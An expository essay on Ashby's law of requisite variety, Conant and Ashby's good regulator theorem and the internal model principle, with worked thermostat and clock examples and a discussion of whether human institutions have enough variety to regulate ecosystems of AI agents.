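# Requisite variety and error-controlled regulation as a basis for governing unpredictable systems

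## Regulation, variety and two ways of responding to disturbance

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in the 1940s. W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), an English psychiatrist, wrote its first textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), while he was director of research at Barnwood House, a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester. He wrote mainly for biologists, and his preface says the book has a medical purpose, which is to find the principles that anyone must follow when trying to restore normal function to a sick organism of "fearful complexity".

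Ashby deliberately framed his question in general terms, asking what any regulator must have to hold a system within bounds. He studied what a machine does rather than what it consists of, and considered everything it could do rather than just what it was doing at the time. This approach allows the same vocabulary to describe an automatic pilot, a reflex and an economy. Ashby expected the parallels between machine, brain and society to be fruitful, but cautioned that knowledge of one field can only suggest laws in another, not prove them.

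### The parts of a regulated system

A regulator is anything that acts to keep chosen outcomes within acceptable limits. A room thermostat is a simple example. If the owner wants the room between 18 and 21 degrees, the room's temperature is the essential variable, the quantity that must stay within limits for regulation to succeed. A disturbance is an event, such as a frost, an open window or a crowd of visitors, that would push the temperature outside those limits if the thermostat did nothing.

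The phrase "essential variable" comes from physiology, and Ashby explained the idea behind it with a mouse and a cat. The mouse can be in many states. Its head may point in different directions, it may have one ear or two, and it may be in four separate pieces. Only some of these states count as a living mouse. The cat's attack changes the mouse's state, and the mouse survives if the new state is still a living one. Ashby remarked that people draw the line around the living states for practical reasons of their own. The thermostat's lower limit of 18 degrees is also a choice, since nothing in the theory makes it the right one. Someone has to choose the bounds before anyone can judge how well a regulator is doing.

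Fourteen years later, Ashby and Roger Conant, a colleague at the University of Illinois, described the arrangement more formally in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). One of their examples is an airport, where the control tower is the regulator. Snow, varying demand and mechanical emergencies are the disturbances, while the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks belong to the rest of the system. Some of the events that could follow are good and the rest are bad. The tower regulates well if, for every disturbance, its action combines with the state of the system to produce a good event. A tower that can handle snow and emergencies separately, but not an emergency during snow, does not meet this definition.

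### Counting in bits

The difficulty of a regulator's job depends on how many different things can happen, which Ashby measures as variety. Variety is either the number of distinguishable states, events or responses in a set, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. Two possibilities have a variety of one bit, four have two bits, and eight have three bits.

If the thermostat's sensor distinguishes sixteen temperatures, it has a variety of 4 bits (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16). If its heater has four settings (off, low, medium and high), the heater has a variety of 2 bits. Eight distinguishable kinds of weather outside add up to 3 bits of disturbance, and a window that may be open or shut adds another bit. Logarithms are convenient here because bits add when the numbers of possibilities multiply. Eight kinds of weather and two window positions make sixteen combinations, or 3 + 1 = 4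 bits.

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator needs a minimum variety of responses to keep outcomes within given bounds under given disturbances. A regulator with fewer responses must sometimes fail, however well it chooses among them.

The variety of a set depends on which distinctions the observer can make. Ashby's example is a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions. An observer close enough to tell the arms apart can distinguish 64 combinations, but a distant observer who can't tell which arm is which can distinguish only 36. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick but not their sex, which gives him 3 bits of discrimination. His wife can tell only their sex, which gives her 1 bit. Together they can sort the chicks into sixteen classes.

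Parts of a system may also vary less freely than they seem to. The sensor and the heater could form 64 combinations (6 bits), but if a fixed rule ties each temperature to one setting, only 16 occur. Ashby called this reduction in variety a constraint. British traffic lights, for example, have three lamps that could show eight patterns but show only four. A driver who knows the constraint can predict the next pattern, and a regulator can likewise use a constraint to avoid preparing for combinations that never occur.

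Entropy refines variety by taking account of how often each possibility occurs, and it is also measured in bits. If the heater spends equal time at each of its four settings, its entropy is the full 2 bits. If it is off half the time, on low a quarter of the time, and on medium and high an eighth of the time each, its entropy falls to 1.75 bits. The heater still has four settings, but an observer learns less, on average, by checking which one it is on.

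### Acting on the error, acting on the cause, and absorbing the blow

An ordinary thermostat responds to a deviation that has already occurred. The room cools, the sensor registers the drop, and the heater comes on. This is error-controlled regulation, better known as feedback. The loop delay is the time between when the deviation starts and when the correction takes effect. The room stays too cold during this delay, while the sensor registers the change and the radiator warms up.

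If the thermostat has a second sensor on the outside wall, it can turn up the heater when frost arrives, before the room loses any warmth. This is cause-controlled regulation, in which the regulator senses the disturbance itself and acts before the outcome deviates.

Conant and Ashby illustrated the difference with a cow. When the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain increases heat production in the muscles and liver. This is error control because the blood must cool before the centre responds. But if an experimenter places a sensitive temperature recorder in the brain and then drives a stream of ice-cold air past the cow, the recorded temperature rises without falling first. The nervous system has sensed the cold at the skin and started heat production before the blood could cool, and the brain centre acts only as a reserve. The example includes no measurements, so it clarifies what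 the two terms mean but doesn't show how much better one method is than the other. Conant and Ashby judged error control inferior because it must let some variation through.

A third means is buffering, which absorbs disturbances passively, without sensing them or choosing a response. Thick walls slow heat loss whatever the weather, and a bank's reserve absorbs losses whatever their origin. A buffer needs no information and has no loop delay, but its capacity is limited. A wall that keeps a room warm through a cold night may not do so through a cold week. Most regulated things, including the cow, combine a buffer with some form of active control.

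### When there is no forecast

Cause control can prevent errors that feedback only corrects, but it requires a sensor in the right place and advance information about what a given disturbance will do and which response will cancel it. A thermostat with an outdoor sensor, for example, needs a rule for how much heat to supply during a frost. If somebody leaves a window open, the outdoor sensor detects nothing unusual and the rule doesn't help. An indoor sensor detects that the room is cold, whatever the cause. An error-controlled regulator can therefore deal with causes that nobody foresaw, as long as one of its responses pushes the essential variable back towards its bounds in time. Feedback is of little use when the first detectable error may be fatal, as when a mouse doesn't detect a cat until it is bitten.

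How far a regulator can rely on forecasts depends on the system. In some systems the parts interact so closely that studying them one by one does not reveal what the whole will do. Ashby pointed out that scientists had long accepted the rule "vary the factors one at a time". He credited Ronald Fisher's experiments on agricultural soils in the 1920s with making it clear that the rule fails in some systems, because changing one factor immediately changes others. Ashby also imagined an experimenter who wires together a large number of identical electrical boxes at random to see what properties the network will have. Even if the experimenter understands each box perfectly, he has no quicker way to find out than to build the network. Where running a system is the only way to know what it will do, the regulator has no forecast to act on and can detect a disturbance's effect only once it occurs.

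For Ashby, this kind of difficulty depends on the observer as well as the system. He called a system "very large" when a particular observer, with particular resources, can't observe it completely, control it completely or do all the calculations needed to predict it. A better-equipped observer might find the same system manageable. A flask of gas was very large for the nineteenth-century physicist who wanted to follow each particle by Newton's laws, and so were the genes of a herd for the stock-breeder trying to mould them.

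Ashby wrote that an observer in this position "must give up any ambition to know the whole system" and should look instead for partial knowledge that is complete within itself and sufficient for his practical purpose. He gave this idea an exact meaning, which multiplication illustrates. Nobody knows the product of every pair of whole numbers, but anyone can know that an even number times any whole number is even, and that odd times odd is odd. These facts are a tiny fraction of the truth about multiplication, but they are complete within themselves because they let us work out whether any product is odd or even from whether each factor is odd or even.

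Some simplifications make a determinate machine look unpredictable. Ashby took a machine with five states, *a* to *e*. State *a* leads to *e*, *c* to *a* and *d* to *b*, while *b* and *e* each lead back to themselves. One observer can't tell *a* from *d*, or *b* from *e*, so he sees only three states. He can still predict every step, because *a* and *d* both lead to *b* or *e*, which look the same to him, *c* always leads to *a*, and *b* and *e* stay where they are. Another observer sees *a*, *b* and *c* as one state, and *d* and *e* as a second. He finds that the first state sometimes persists and sometimes changes to the second, so he concludes that the machine is not determinate. The two observers disagree because they keep different distinctions between the machine's states.

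A thermostat doesn't need to measure the motion of every molecule in the room, because temperature summarizes that motion and behaves regularly enough to act on. Whoever regulates a very large system has to find a similar quantity, but one may not exist, or it may not show trouble early enough.

### Agents and institutions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, for example to search files, run programs or send messages. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes existing definitions as "nebulous" and combines elements of them rather than choosing one. It also traces the idea of an artificial agent through several disciplines, including cybernetics. It cautions that "pursue" is shorthand for a computational process and does not imply human-like intention, and the same applies here.

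An agent ecosystem is a population of many AI agents whose actions affect one another, whether different parties run them or one party runs a large number. Many agents are already at work, though they are concentrated in some fields. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed millions of interactions with them. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all the tool calls that agents made through the company's public programming interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. These data cover only one company's traffic, and they show where agents act, not how many are running at any moment or how much they affect each other.

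The last point matters to anyone who has to regulate them. Among *n* parts there are *n*² − *n* possible one-way influences, so a thousand agents could have 999,000. If each agent had only two distinguishable states, the thousand together would have a variety of 1,000 bits, compared with 4 bits for the thermostat's sensor. These are upper limits, since most agents may never meet. Ashby noted that when parts respond only above a threshold, a large network splits into smaller groups that are temporarily independent of one another. One of his examples was how much damage a citizen will tolerate before taking legal action. As thresholds rise, the reacting groups shrink, and each becomes easier to study and keep within bounds.

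This way of reducing the variety that reaches a regulator, by constraining the system or filtering reports about it, is called attenuation. Amplification instead increases the variety of the regulator's own responses by adding people, delegating or using machines. Public agencies, courts, stock exchanges and company safety teams do both. It is uncertain whether these methods can give human institutions enough variety, soon enough, to regulate fast ecosystems of AI agents whose behaviour nobody can predict.

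Useful figures are missing even for the narrower field of AI research done by AI. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not show whether people's ability to oversee this research can keep pace as it accelerates. They propose new metrics to track this.

The evidence is of several kinds. A theorem can establish what no regulator could do, whatever it is made of, provided the theorem's assumptions hold. Ashby observed that a system's size alone does not make such a theorem false, but may change whether the theorem applies to that system. Experiments can show what people and simulated agents do when they act as the regulator, under conditions much simpler than a market or a ministry. Observations of fast markets and working AI agents are made at real speeds and with real stakes, but usually without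 a comparison group. The only evidence on how institutions behave over decades is histories and statistics, and it is often hard to tell from these what would have happened if the regulator had done nothing.

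## What the law of requisite variety proves

Ashby proved the law with a game played on a table of rows and columns. One player, D, represents the disturbances and picks a row. The other, R, is the regulator, who sees the row and then picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet holds the outcome, and R wins if it is in a set of acceptable outcomes chosen before play began.

Whether R can win depends on the table. In one of Ashby's examples, D has five moves, R has four, and the cells hold the letters *a*, *b* and *d*. Every row has an *a*, so R can always force an *a*. Two rows have no *b*, so R can't always force a *b*, and R always loses if the target is *c*, which isn't in the table. Ashby conceded that little could be said about all possible tables, and he restricted his theorem to those in which no column contains the same outcome twice. Each column is one of R's moves, so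 in such a table R can get the same outcome from two disturbances only by answering them with different moves.

### Counting the outcomes

Suppose a disturbance knocks the only hand of a clock to one of the twelve hours. The regulator has three responses: leave the hand alone, turn it back one hour, or turn it back two.

| Hand knocked to | Leave it | Back one hour | Back two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
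| 1 | 1 | **12** | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | **12** |
| 3 | **3** | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | **3** | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | **3** |
| 6 | **6** | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | **6** | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | **6** |
| 9 | **9** | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | **9** | 8 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | **9** |
| 12 | **12** | 11 | 10 |

No column repeats an hour, so the condition holds. R's strategy is a choice of one cell in each of the twelve rows. An hour appears at most once in each of the three columns, so it can fill at most three of the chosen cells. The twelve chosen cells must therefore contain at least four different hours. By the same argument, in any table that meets the condition, the number of outcomes can't be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

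The cells in bold show a strategy that reaches this minimum, with the hand always ending at 3, 6, 9 or 12. In some tables, no strategy can reach the minimum. Ashby's own example has nine disturbances and three responses, so there must be at least three outcomes, but its letters are arranged so that R can't get below five.

The number of responses R needs therefore depends on how many outcomes are acceptable. To bring the hand to 12 every time, R needs twelve responses. If two hours are acceptable, R needs at least six, and if four are acceptable, at least three. A band of five hours still requires three responses, because 12 divided by 5 is 2.4 and the number of responses must be whole.

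A regulator must have enough responses, and they must be the right ones. Suppose the acceptable hours are the four from 12 to 3. Three responses would be enough if they turned the hand back by zero, four or eight hours. The three in the table would not always work, because they could return a hand knocked to 8 only as far as 6.

When variety is measured in bits, the law's division becomes subtraction. Twelve disturbances have a variety of 3.58 bits and three responses have 1.58, which leaves at least 2 bits of variety in the outcomes, or four distinct outcomes. Ashby summed up the law as "variety can destroy variety".

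### The law in terms of entropy

The counting proof takes no account of how often each disturbance occurs. Ashby also proved a version for disturbances that arrive in a continual stream, some more often than others:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

H(E) is the entropy of the outcomes, which a regulator tries to keep low, and H(D) is the entropy of the disturbances. H(R) is the entropy of the regulator's responses, a measure of how varied its behaviour is over time. H(R|D) is the entropy left in the responses once the disturbance is known. It is zero if the regulator always responds to the same disturbance in the same way, and positive otherwise.

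The derivation starts from the condition on the columns, which now reads H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). For a given response, that is, the outcomes are at least as uncertain as the disturbances. There are two ways to write the joint entropy of disturbances and responses, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R). Putting H(E|R) in place of H(D|R) can only make the right-hand side larger or leave it the same. That side is then the joint entropy of responses and outcomes, which can't exceed H(R) + H(E). Taking H(R) from both sides gives the law. (In the electronic text of Ashby's book the last line has H(E|D) where these steps require H(R|D).)

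Suppose the clock's twelve disturbances are equally likely. A regulator that follows the bold cells has an H(R) of 1.58 bits and an H(R|D) of zero, so the outcomes must keep at least 2 bits of uncertainty, and they keep exactly 2. If the regulator picks among its three responses at random, H(R) and H(R|D) are both 1.58 bits and cancel, leaving the outcomes as uncertain as if the regulator had done nothing. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, an entry in an online reference work on cybernetics, treats knowing which action suits which disturbance as a separate requirement from having a range of actions.

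A low H(R|D) doesn't prove that a regulator has this knowledge, because a regulator can be consistently wrong. For example, it could leave the hand alone when it points to 12, 1, 2 or 3, turn it back one hour from any position between 4 and 7, and turn it back two hours from any position between 8 and 11. It would always respond to the same position in the same way and would use all its responses equally often, but the hand would still end up at ten different hours.

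### The regulator as a channel

The entropy version connects the law to communication engineering. Claude Shannon had proved in his tenth theorem that a correction channel can remove no more noise from a message than the amount of information the channel can carry. Ashby treated the disturbance as the noise and the regulator as the correction channel. The message has zero entropy because the regulator tries to keep the outcome constant. It follows that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity to carry information. Ashby returned to the link in a 1958 paper, *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, where he explained that he had noticed it only after finding his own law in biology.

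One of Ashby's exercises applies the law to a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the enemy's 10 million. The general can dictate 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, or 360,000 bits, so even perfect intelligence would not give him complete regulation. More signallers would help him little unless he could also issue more orders.

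The law can also be used in reverse, to estimate a limit on the disturbances from the capacity of a regulator that works. A ship's bridge can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, about 6.3 bits a second in all. Experience shows that this is normally enough, so the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten the ship can't normally require a higher rate.

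If people can change a regulator's target, the regulator needs enough capacity to handle their instructions as well as the disturbances. In another exercise, someone wants to steer an outcome at 20 bits a second, while disturbances would make it vary by 2 bits a second without regulation. The regulator must receive both streams and act at 22 bits a second or more.

### When one response fits every disturbance

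Many real tables don't meet the condition on the columns. Ashby gave the example of a butler who doesn't know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs. B, so the butler can satisfy any of the three guests with two bottles.

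Ashby extended the theorem to cover such cases. If an outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the least possible number of outcomes is the number of disturbances divided by the product of *k* and the number of responses. With twelve disturbances, three responses and a *k* of 2, R might hold the outcomes to two instead of four. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, another entry in Principia Cybernetica Web, attributes this allowance to buffering, such as that provided by a room's thick walls.

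In the extreme case, a column has the same outcome in every row. This would happen if the clock's regulator had a fourth response that locked the hand at 12. That response would counter all twelve disturbances, or any larger number, so the regulator would need no variety and no information about the disturbance, but the clock would no longer tell the time.

Stopping everything works the same way whether a factory shuts down, an exchange halts trading, or an operator cuts off an AI agent's tools. It requires little variety, but the system does not function during the stop. If the people who set the bounds count continued service among the essential variables, a stopped system is outside the bounds, so stopping no longer solves their problem. A common compromise is to let the system run and stop it only in an emergency. This requires two responses, or 1 bit of variety, and a sensor that can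 tell an emergency from ordinary trouble.

Some systems have no such response. An airport's control tower can stop departures, but aircraft already in the air keep burning fuel, so the outcome still depends on their state when the order came. An ecosystem of AI agents may be more like the airport than the clock if many parties run the agents and nobody can stop them all, or if some of their actions can't be undone.

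### Constraint, and what to count

Ashby argued that a large system is hard to regulate because of the variety of its disturbances, not its size. Larger systems tend to have more variety because each extra part may start in an unknown state or let in disturbances of its own. If a regulator's capacity is fixed, there is a limit to what it can achieve, however its internal parts are rearranged. An economist with limited capacity may choose which aspect of the economy to regulate, and a psychotherapist may choose which symptoms to neglect, but neither can regulate everything. Ashby compared this limit to Ronald Fisher's discovery that a set of data yields only a limited amount of information, however clever the statistician.

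He saw three ways out. The people in charge can lower their standards, which he thought "somewhat trivial", or they can enlarge the regulator. If they can do neither, their only remaining option is to discover that the disturbances vary less than they seemed to, because a constraint ties them together.

A constraint on disturbances can greatly reduce the variety a regulator must handle. *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (Adams, Hitefield and colleagues, 2013) works through one of Ashby's exercises, in which a disturbance has ten components, each with a value from 1 to 4. If the components vary independently, there are 1,048,576 combinations, or 20 bits. If neighbouring components can differ by no more than one, only 21,892 combinations remain, or 14.4 bits. A regulator that uses this constraint could ignore all but about one forty-eighth of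 the original combinations.

Prediction depends on constraint too. Ashby pointed out that an anti-aircraft gunner can aim ahead of an aircraft only because the aircraft can't jump from one point of the sky to another. When nobody can predict how a system will behave, either the system has few constraints or nobody has found them. Its regulator then has to allow for many possibilities, some of which may never occur.

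The count also depends on the goal. Ashby's press photographer has twenty subjects that differ in distance and lighting, so the camera must have at least twenty settings. If all twenty were at the same distance in the same light, one setting would be enough, even if their faces differed. Gershenson (2014), in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, states the law more loosely, without this condition, as the rule that a controller must have at least as much variety as the thing it controls. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, are stricter and count two states of the environment as different only if they require different behaviour from the system.

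On this way of counting, an institution that oversees AI agents needs a response for each group of disturbances that no other response will handle, rather than one for everything the agents might do. There may be far fewer groups than behaviours, but someone has to find out what the groups are, and for a new kind of system that may mean waiting for things to go wrong.

### Variety at every scale

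A single count of variety also doesn't show whether the parts of a regulator can act together. The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam argued in 2004 that variety in Ashby's sense is a form of complexity, and that complexity depends on the scale at which one describes a system. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) gives the example of raindrops on a hard surface. The surface needs no response to each drop, but a large blow will destroy it without one, and Ashby's law doesn't distinguish the two. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) applies the idea to military units and concludes that good control in a complex environment takes both variety and scale.

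Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam formalized this. They divided the regulator into parts and paired each part with the conditions that require distinct responses from it. The regulator "matches" its environment if no part responds the same way to two conditions that require different responses. They also defined a complexity profile, which gives a system's complexity in bits at each scale. The finest scale includes every detail of every part, and larger scales include only what many parts do in common. For the profiles they constructed, they proved that a regulator that matches its environment must be at least as complex as the environment at every scale.

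In one of their examples, a single national education policy can't match the needs of towns that differ from each other, because it has too little variety at the scale of the town. The opposite failure occurs when every city sets its own policy towards a corporation that operates nationwide. The cities have plenty of variety between them but don't act together. Similarly, an army of ants may have more fine-grained complexity than its surroundings and still be unable to move a large object unless the ants coordinate.

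Coordination among parts increases complexity at larger scales but reduces it at the finest scale. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam expressed this trade-off as a sum rule, under which complexity added up over all scales is constant for parts with given individual behaviour. For example, the thousand two-state agents mentioned earlier, each equally likely to be in either state, have 1,000 bits of complexity at the finest scale and none above it if they vary independently. If they always switch together, they have 1 bit at every scale from one agent to a thousand. The total is 1,000 in both cases. A constraint that makes agents behave alike therefore shortens the list of possible disturbances but makes each disturbance bigger. A thousand inspectors acting independently would be badly equipped to deal with such large disturbances.

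Like Ashby's count, the theorem can show that a match is impossible but never that one exists, because a regulator may pass the test at every scale and still choose the wrong responses. The profile also depends on how the analyst divides the system. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam used this to make the test stricter, since a true match must pass under every division, provided the analyst divides regulator and environment in the same way. Their mathematics does not specify how the parts come to act together. For example, two unconnected thermostats will switch on at the same moment if their rooms happen to cool together.

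### Capacity, use and time

A regulator may have responses that it never uses. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) distinguished intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do in practice. A heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but it will fail in one if its owner has set it never to run at full power to save fuel. Chin and colleagues argued that Ashby's law applies to effective variety. In terms of the game, intrinsic variety is the number of columns on the table, while H(R) measures the columns that R actually plays. An agency that has broad legal powers but only ever uses two of them has an effective variety of at most 1 bit.

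Chin and colleagues also described temporal variety, the ability to sense and act often enough. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year won't keep a room warm, however strong the heater. They gave the example of the Swiss air force, which in 2014 operated only during business hours and had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident occurred outside those hours. They also counted being swamped as a form of insufficient variety. A company that can answer any one freedom-of-information request may miss its legal deadline if a thousand arrive at once.

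Counting rows and columns misses both problems, because the game has no clock and D makes one move at a time. The channel version measures capacity in bits per second, so a flood of requests appears as a higher rate. But a channel with ample capacity may still deliver each correction too late, and the law of requisite variety doesn't contain the mathematics needed to analyze delay.

### Is it a law, and does it apply to societies?

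Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law "not a generally applicable law but a limited tautology". Ashby would have accepted part of this. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three can't. No invention could overturn it, because it concerns the possible arrangements of entries in a table and not the properties of machines. He admitted that it is trite in simple cases. But a theorem that follows from its assumptions by logic alone can still be useful to people who had not drawn the conclusion. For example, the general who hires more signallers could have caught the mistake with a few lines of arithmetic.

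Dewhurst's second complaint is harder to answer. He argued that people who treat the law as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of contrary phenomena and may miss options when they design a controller. The butler's sherry and the locked hand show how this could happen. Designers who believe that every disturbance needs its own response won't look for a response that handles many at once, or for a buffer that removes the need to respond. They can avoid this mistake by checking whether the condition on the columns holds before drawing conclusions from the count. Where it fails, the bound is lower, and in the extreme case it disappears.

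Another objection is that variety depends on the observer, which is true. In *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, a web page on his system theory, the observer begins by deciding which variables matter to a goal already given. But once the goal, the disturbances and the responses are fixed, two observers who look at the same table must get the same answer. Ashby noted that the boundary between the system and its disturbances is often arbitrary too, but thought that one could usually draw it differently without much effect on the conclusions.

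The difficulty is greater when nobody can list the disturbances in advance, as with new kinds of AI agent. A partial list is still useful, because adding disturbances to it can never reduce the number of responses needed. A regulator with too few responses for the known disturbances will therefore also have too few for the full list. But an institution that can handle every known disturbance may still meet one that it can't.

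The objection that applying the law to societies is loose analogy is strongest against careless uses. *Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, the introduction to a reprint of one of Ashby's papers, says that many later references to the law distort what he wrote or have little connection with it. Ashby himself was not always careful. He wrote that under the law Hitler's control over Germany, commonly called total, amounted to "1 man-power, and no more". He added that the future would have to test this claim, and that its chief virtue was to be exact. But the figure only looks exact, because he did not list the disturbances, state any bounds or measure anyone's capacity.

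Societies also differ from the clock because people react to being regulated. Ashby briefly considered contests in which threat and parry alternate, and noted that his table of outcomes is the same as the pay-off matrix in game theory. The theorem still holds if each row stands for a sequence of attacks and each column for a sequence of replies, but such a table soon becomes too large to write down.

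The law supports firmer conclusions when a task is narrow enough for its demands and possible responses to be counted. An office that must answer requests by a legal deadline knows how many arrive, how many kinds need different treatment and how many its staff can handle in a day. It can use these figures to show that it must sometimes fail. A claim that human institutions lack the variety to govern AI agents likewise needs a stated goal, a list of disturbances that call for different responses, and evidence of which responses the institution would actually use.

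## Whether a good regulator must contain a model

The law of requisite variety sets a minimum on a regulator's responses but does not specify what the regulator must know to choose among them. Conant and Ashby answered in the title of their 1970 paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Researchers were already modelling the air traffic around New York, the hormones of pregnant sheep and the flow of money between banking centres because they hoped a model might help. Conant and Ashby believed they had shown that model-making was "compulsory" rather than optional. They concluded that a brain, insofar as it succeeds in keeping its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its environment.

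The theorem in "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" is much narrower than the title. If the title were literally true, an agency would have to be able to model an ecosystem of AI agents to regulate it well.

### The proof on a small table

Conant and Ashby called a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action when the system is in the same state.

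Suppose a house is exposed to three kinds of weather, and its regulator can turn the heater on, leave it off, or leave it off and open the window. The house counts as comfortable between 18 and 21 degrees.

| Weather (share of days) | Heater on | Heater off | Window open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost (1/2) | comfortable | cold | cold |
| Cloud (1/4) | comfortable | comfortable | cold |
| Sun (1/4) | hot | comfortable | cold |

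If a regulator turns the heater on in three out of four frosts, with probability 1/2 on cloudy days, and never on sunny days, the room is cold on 1/8 of all days and comfortable on the other 7/8. The entropy of the outcomes is therefore 0.54 bits.

The proof depends on a lemma that an optimal regulator never gets two different outcomes from the same state. When a fixed amount of probability is split between two outcomes, entropy is highest if the split is equal and falls as it becomes more unequal. A regulator that gets two outcomes from one state can therefore always lower the entropy by moving probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall. In the house, heating in half of the frosts gives an entropy of 0.81 bits, heating in three-quarters gives 0.54, and heating in all of them gives zero.

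The lemma permits the coin toss on cloudy days, because both actions leave the room comfortable. Conant and Ashby regarded such randomness as unnecessary complexity, so in a separate step they picked one of the equivalent actions and gave it a probability of one. The result is a function from weather to action, such as "on in frost, off otherwise". A designer can find the best regulator by searching only among such functions. This table allows 27 of them, and most are not optimal, because a regulator can consistently choose the wrong action.

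### What the title adds to the theorem

The right-hand column of the table shows how little the theorem requires. A regulator that opens the window every day makes the room cold every day, so the entropy is zero. The regulator takes one action in each state, so its action is a function of the state. By the paper's definitions it is a simplest optimal regulator, but its behaviour contains no information about the weather.

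The room also stays permanently outside the acceptable temperature range. Conant and Ashby first defined a good regulator as one that produces good events, but their proof uses entropy, which measures how much outcomes vary, not whether they are good. They also assumed that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes, and dismissed other cases as a complication that would not affect the proof. In this example, a regulator that keeps the house comfortable and one that keeps it cold are tied on entropy, even though their outcomes differ.

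The proof also assumes that the regulator has access to the state of the system. It describes a regulator only by the probability of each action in each state, and leaves out how the regulator detects the state, what it must remember and how it learns which action to take. An ordinary thermostat senses only the room, whose temperature depends partly on what the heater did earlier. Conant and Ashby held that the theorem covers this case too, because information about the disturbance reaches the regulator through the system. But the proof concerns a single choice, with no loop in which one action alters the next state. If we apply the theorem moment by moment, treating the present room temperature as the state, it shows only that the heater's setting should depend on that temperature in a fixed way.

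Several readers have objected that none of this amounts to modelling. The mathematician John Baez found the paper's notation so unusual, and its hypotheses so unclear, that he wrote down his own guess at the theorem. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, called the title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. Alfred Harwood, who wrote a step-by-step account of the proof, accepts the theorem as a neat result about random variables but doubts that it is useful to think of it as being about models. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree with Baez and Wentworth that the original paper fails to show what its title claims, since it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Conant and Ashby had conceded this limit in their own comments on the theorem.

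The objections show that the stronger conclusion requires stronger assumptions. They don't refute the mathematics or show that regulators can do without models.

### How limited memory can force a model

In Wentworth's repair of the theorem, the regulator receives data, keeps a summary and loses the rest. It later learns which task it faces and must act on the summary and this new information. Wentworth also replaced entropy with expected utility, the average value of the results, so that a steadily cold house no longer counts as a success. The question is how small the summary can be while still letting the regulator act as well as possible in every task.

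Suppose the morning caretaker of a village hall reads the weather forecast and leaves a note for the evening caretaker, who never sees the forecast. The forecast puts the chance of frost at 10, 40 or 70 per cent. If the hall hosts only concerts, which are worth heating for only when the chance of frost is above 50 per cent, the note can be "heat" or "don't heat". But suppose the hall sometimes hosts a flower show, which is worth heating for when the chance is above 20 per cent, and the morning caretaker doesn't know which event is coming. The note must then distinguish all three forecasts, because a concert requires different actions at 40 and 70 per cent and a flower show requires different actions at 10 and 40. The shortest adequate note still omits everything else, such as who issued the forecast.

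The general proof has the same pattern. If two data sets support the same probabilities for the system's states, they pose the same decision problem, so the smallest summary does not distinguish them. If they support different probabilities, the summary must distinguish them, provided that at least one possible task requires a different action. The smallest summary therefore corresponds exactly to the Bayesian posterior (the probabilities that the data support), which most people would call a model.

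The result depends heavily on the proviso about tasks, because with one fixed task the caretaker's note shrinks to a single bit. It also depends on limited storage, because a regulator with unlimited storage could keep every forecast unread and work out the probabilities when it needed them. Like Conant and Ashby's theorem, the repaired version applies only to optimal regulators, and few institutions are optimal.

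### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more exact result about models, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. To drive the error to zero against a given class of disturbances, even if the controlled system differs slightly from its description, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances.

A steady frost is the simplest case. Suppose a room loses 0.1 kilowatts for each degree it is warmer than the outside air, which is 20 degrees colder than the target. Holding the room at the target takes 2 kilowatts. A heater that supplies 0.9 kilowatts for each degree of error settles at 2 degrees below the target, where heat supplied and heat lost are both 1.8 kilowatts. Raising the supply to 1.9 kilowatts per degree reduces the error to 1 degree but does not eliminate it, because this heater gives no heat when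 there is no error.

An integrator solves the problem by adding up the error over time and setting the heat according to the total. When the error reaches zero, the total stops changing and the heater keeps supplying 2 kilowatts. The controller now contains a quantity that stays constant by itself, as the disturbance does. If the disturbance instead rises and falls in a regular wave, such as an idealized daily temperature cycle, the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency. A designer who knew the exact heat loss could preset the heat without an integrator, but the preset would be wrong once a new window changed the loss.

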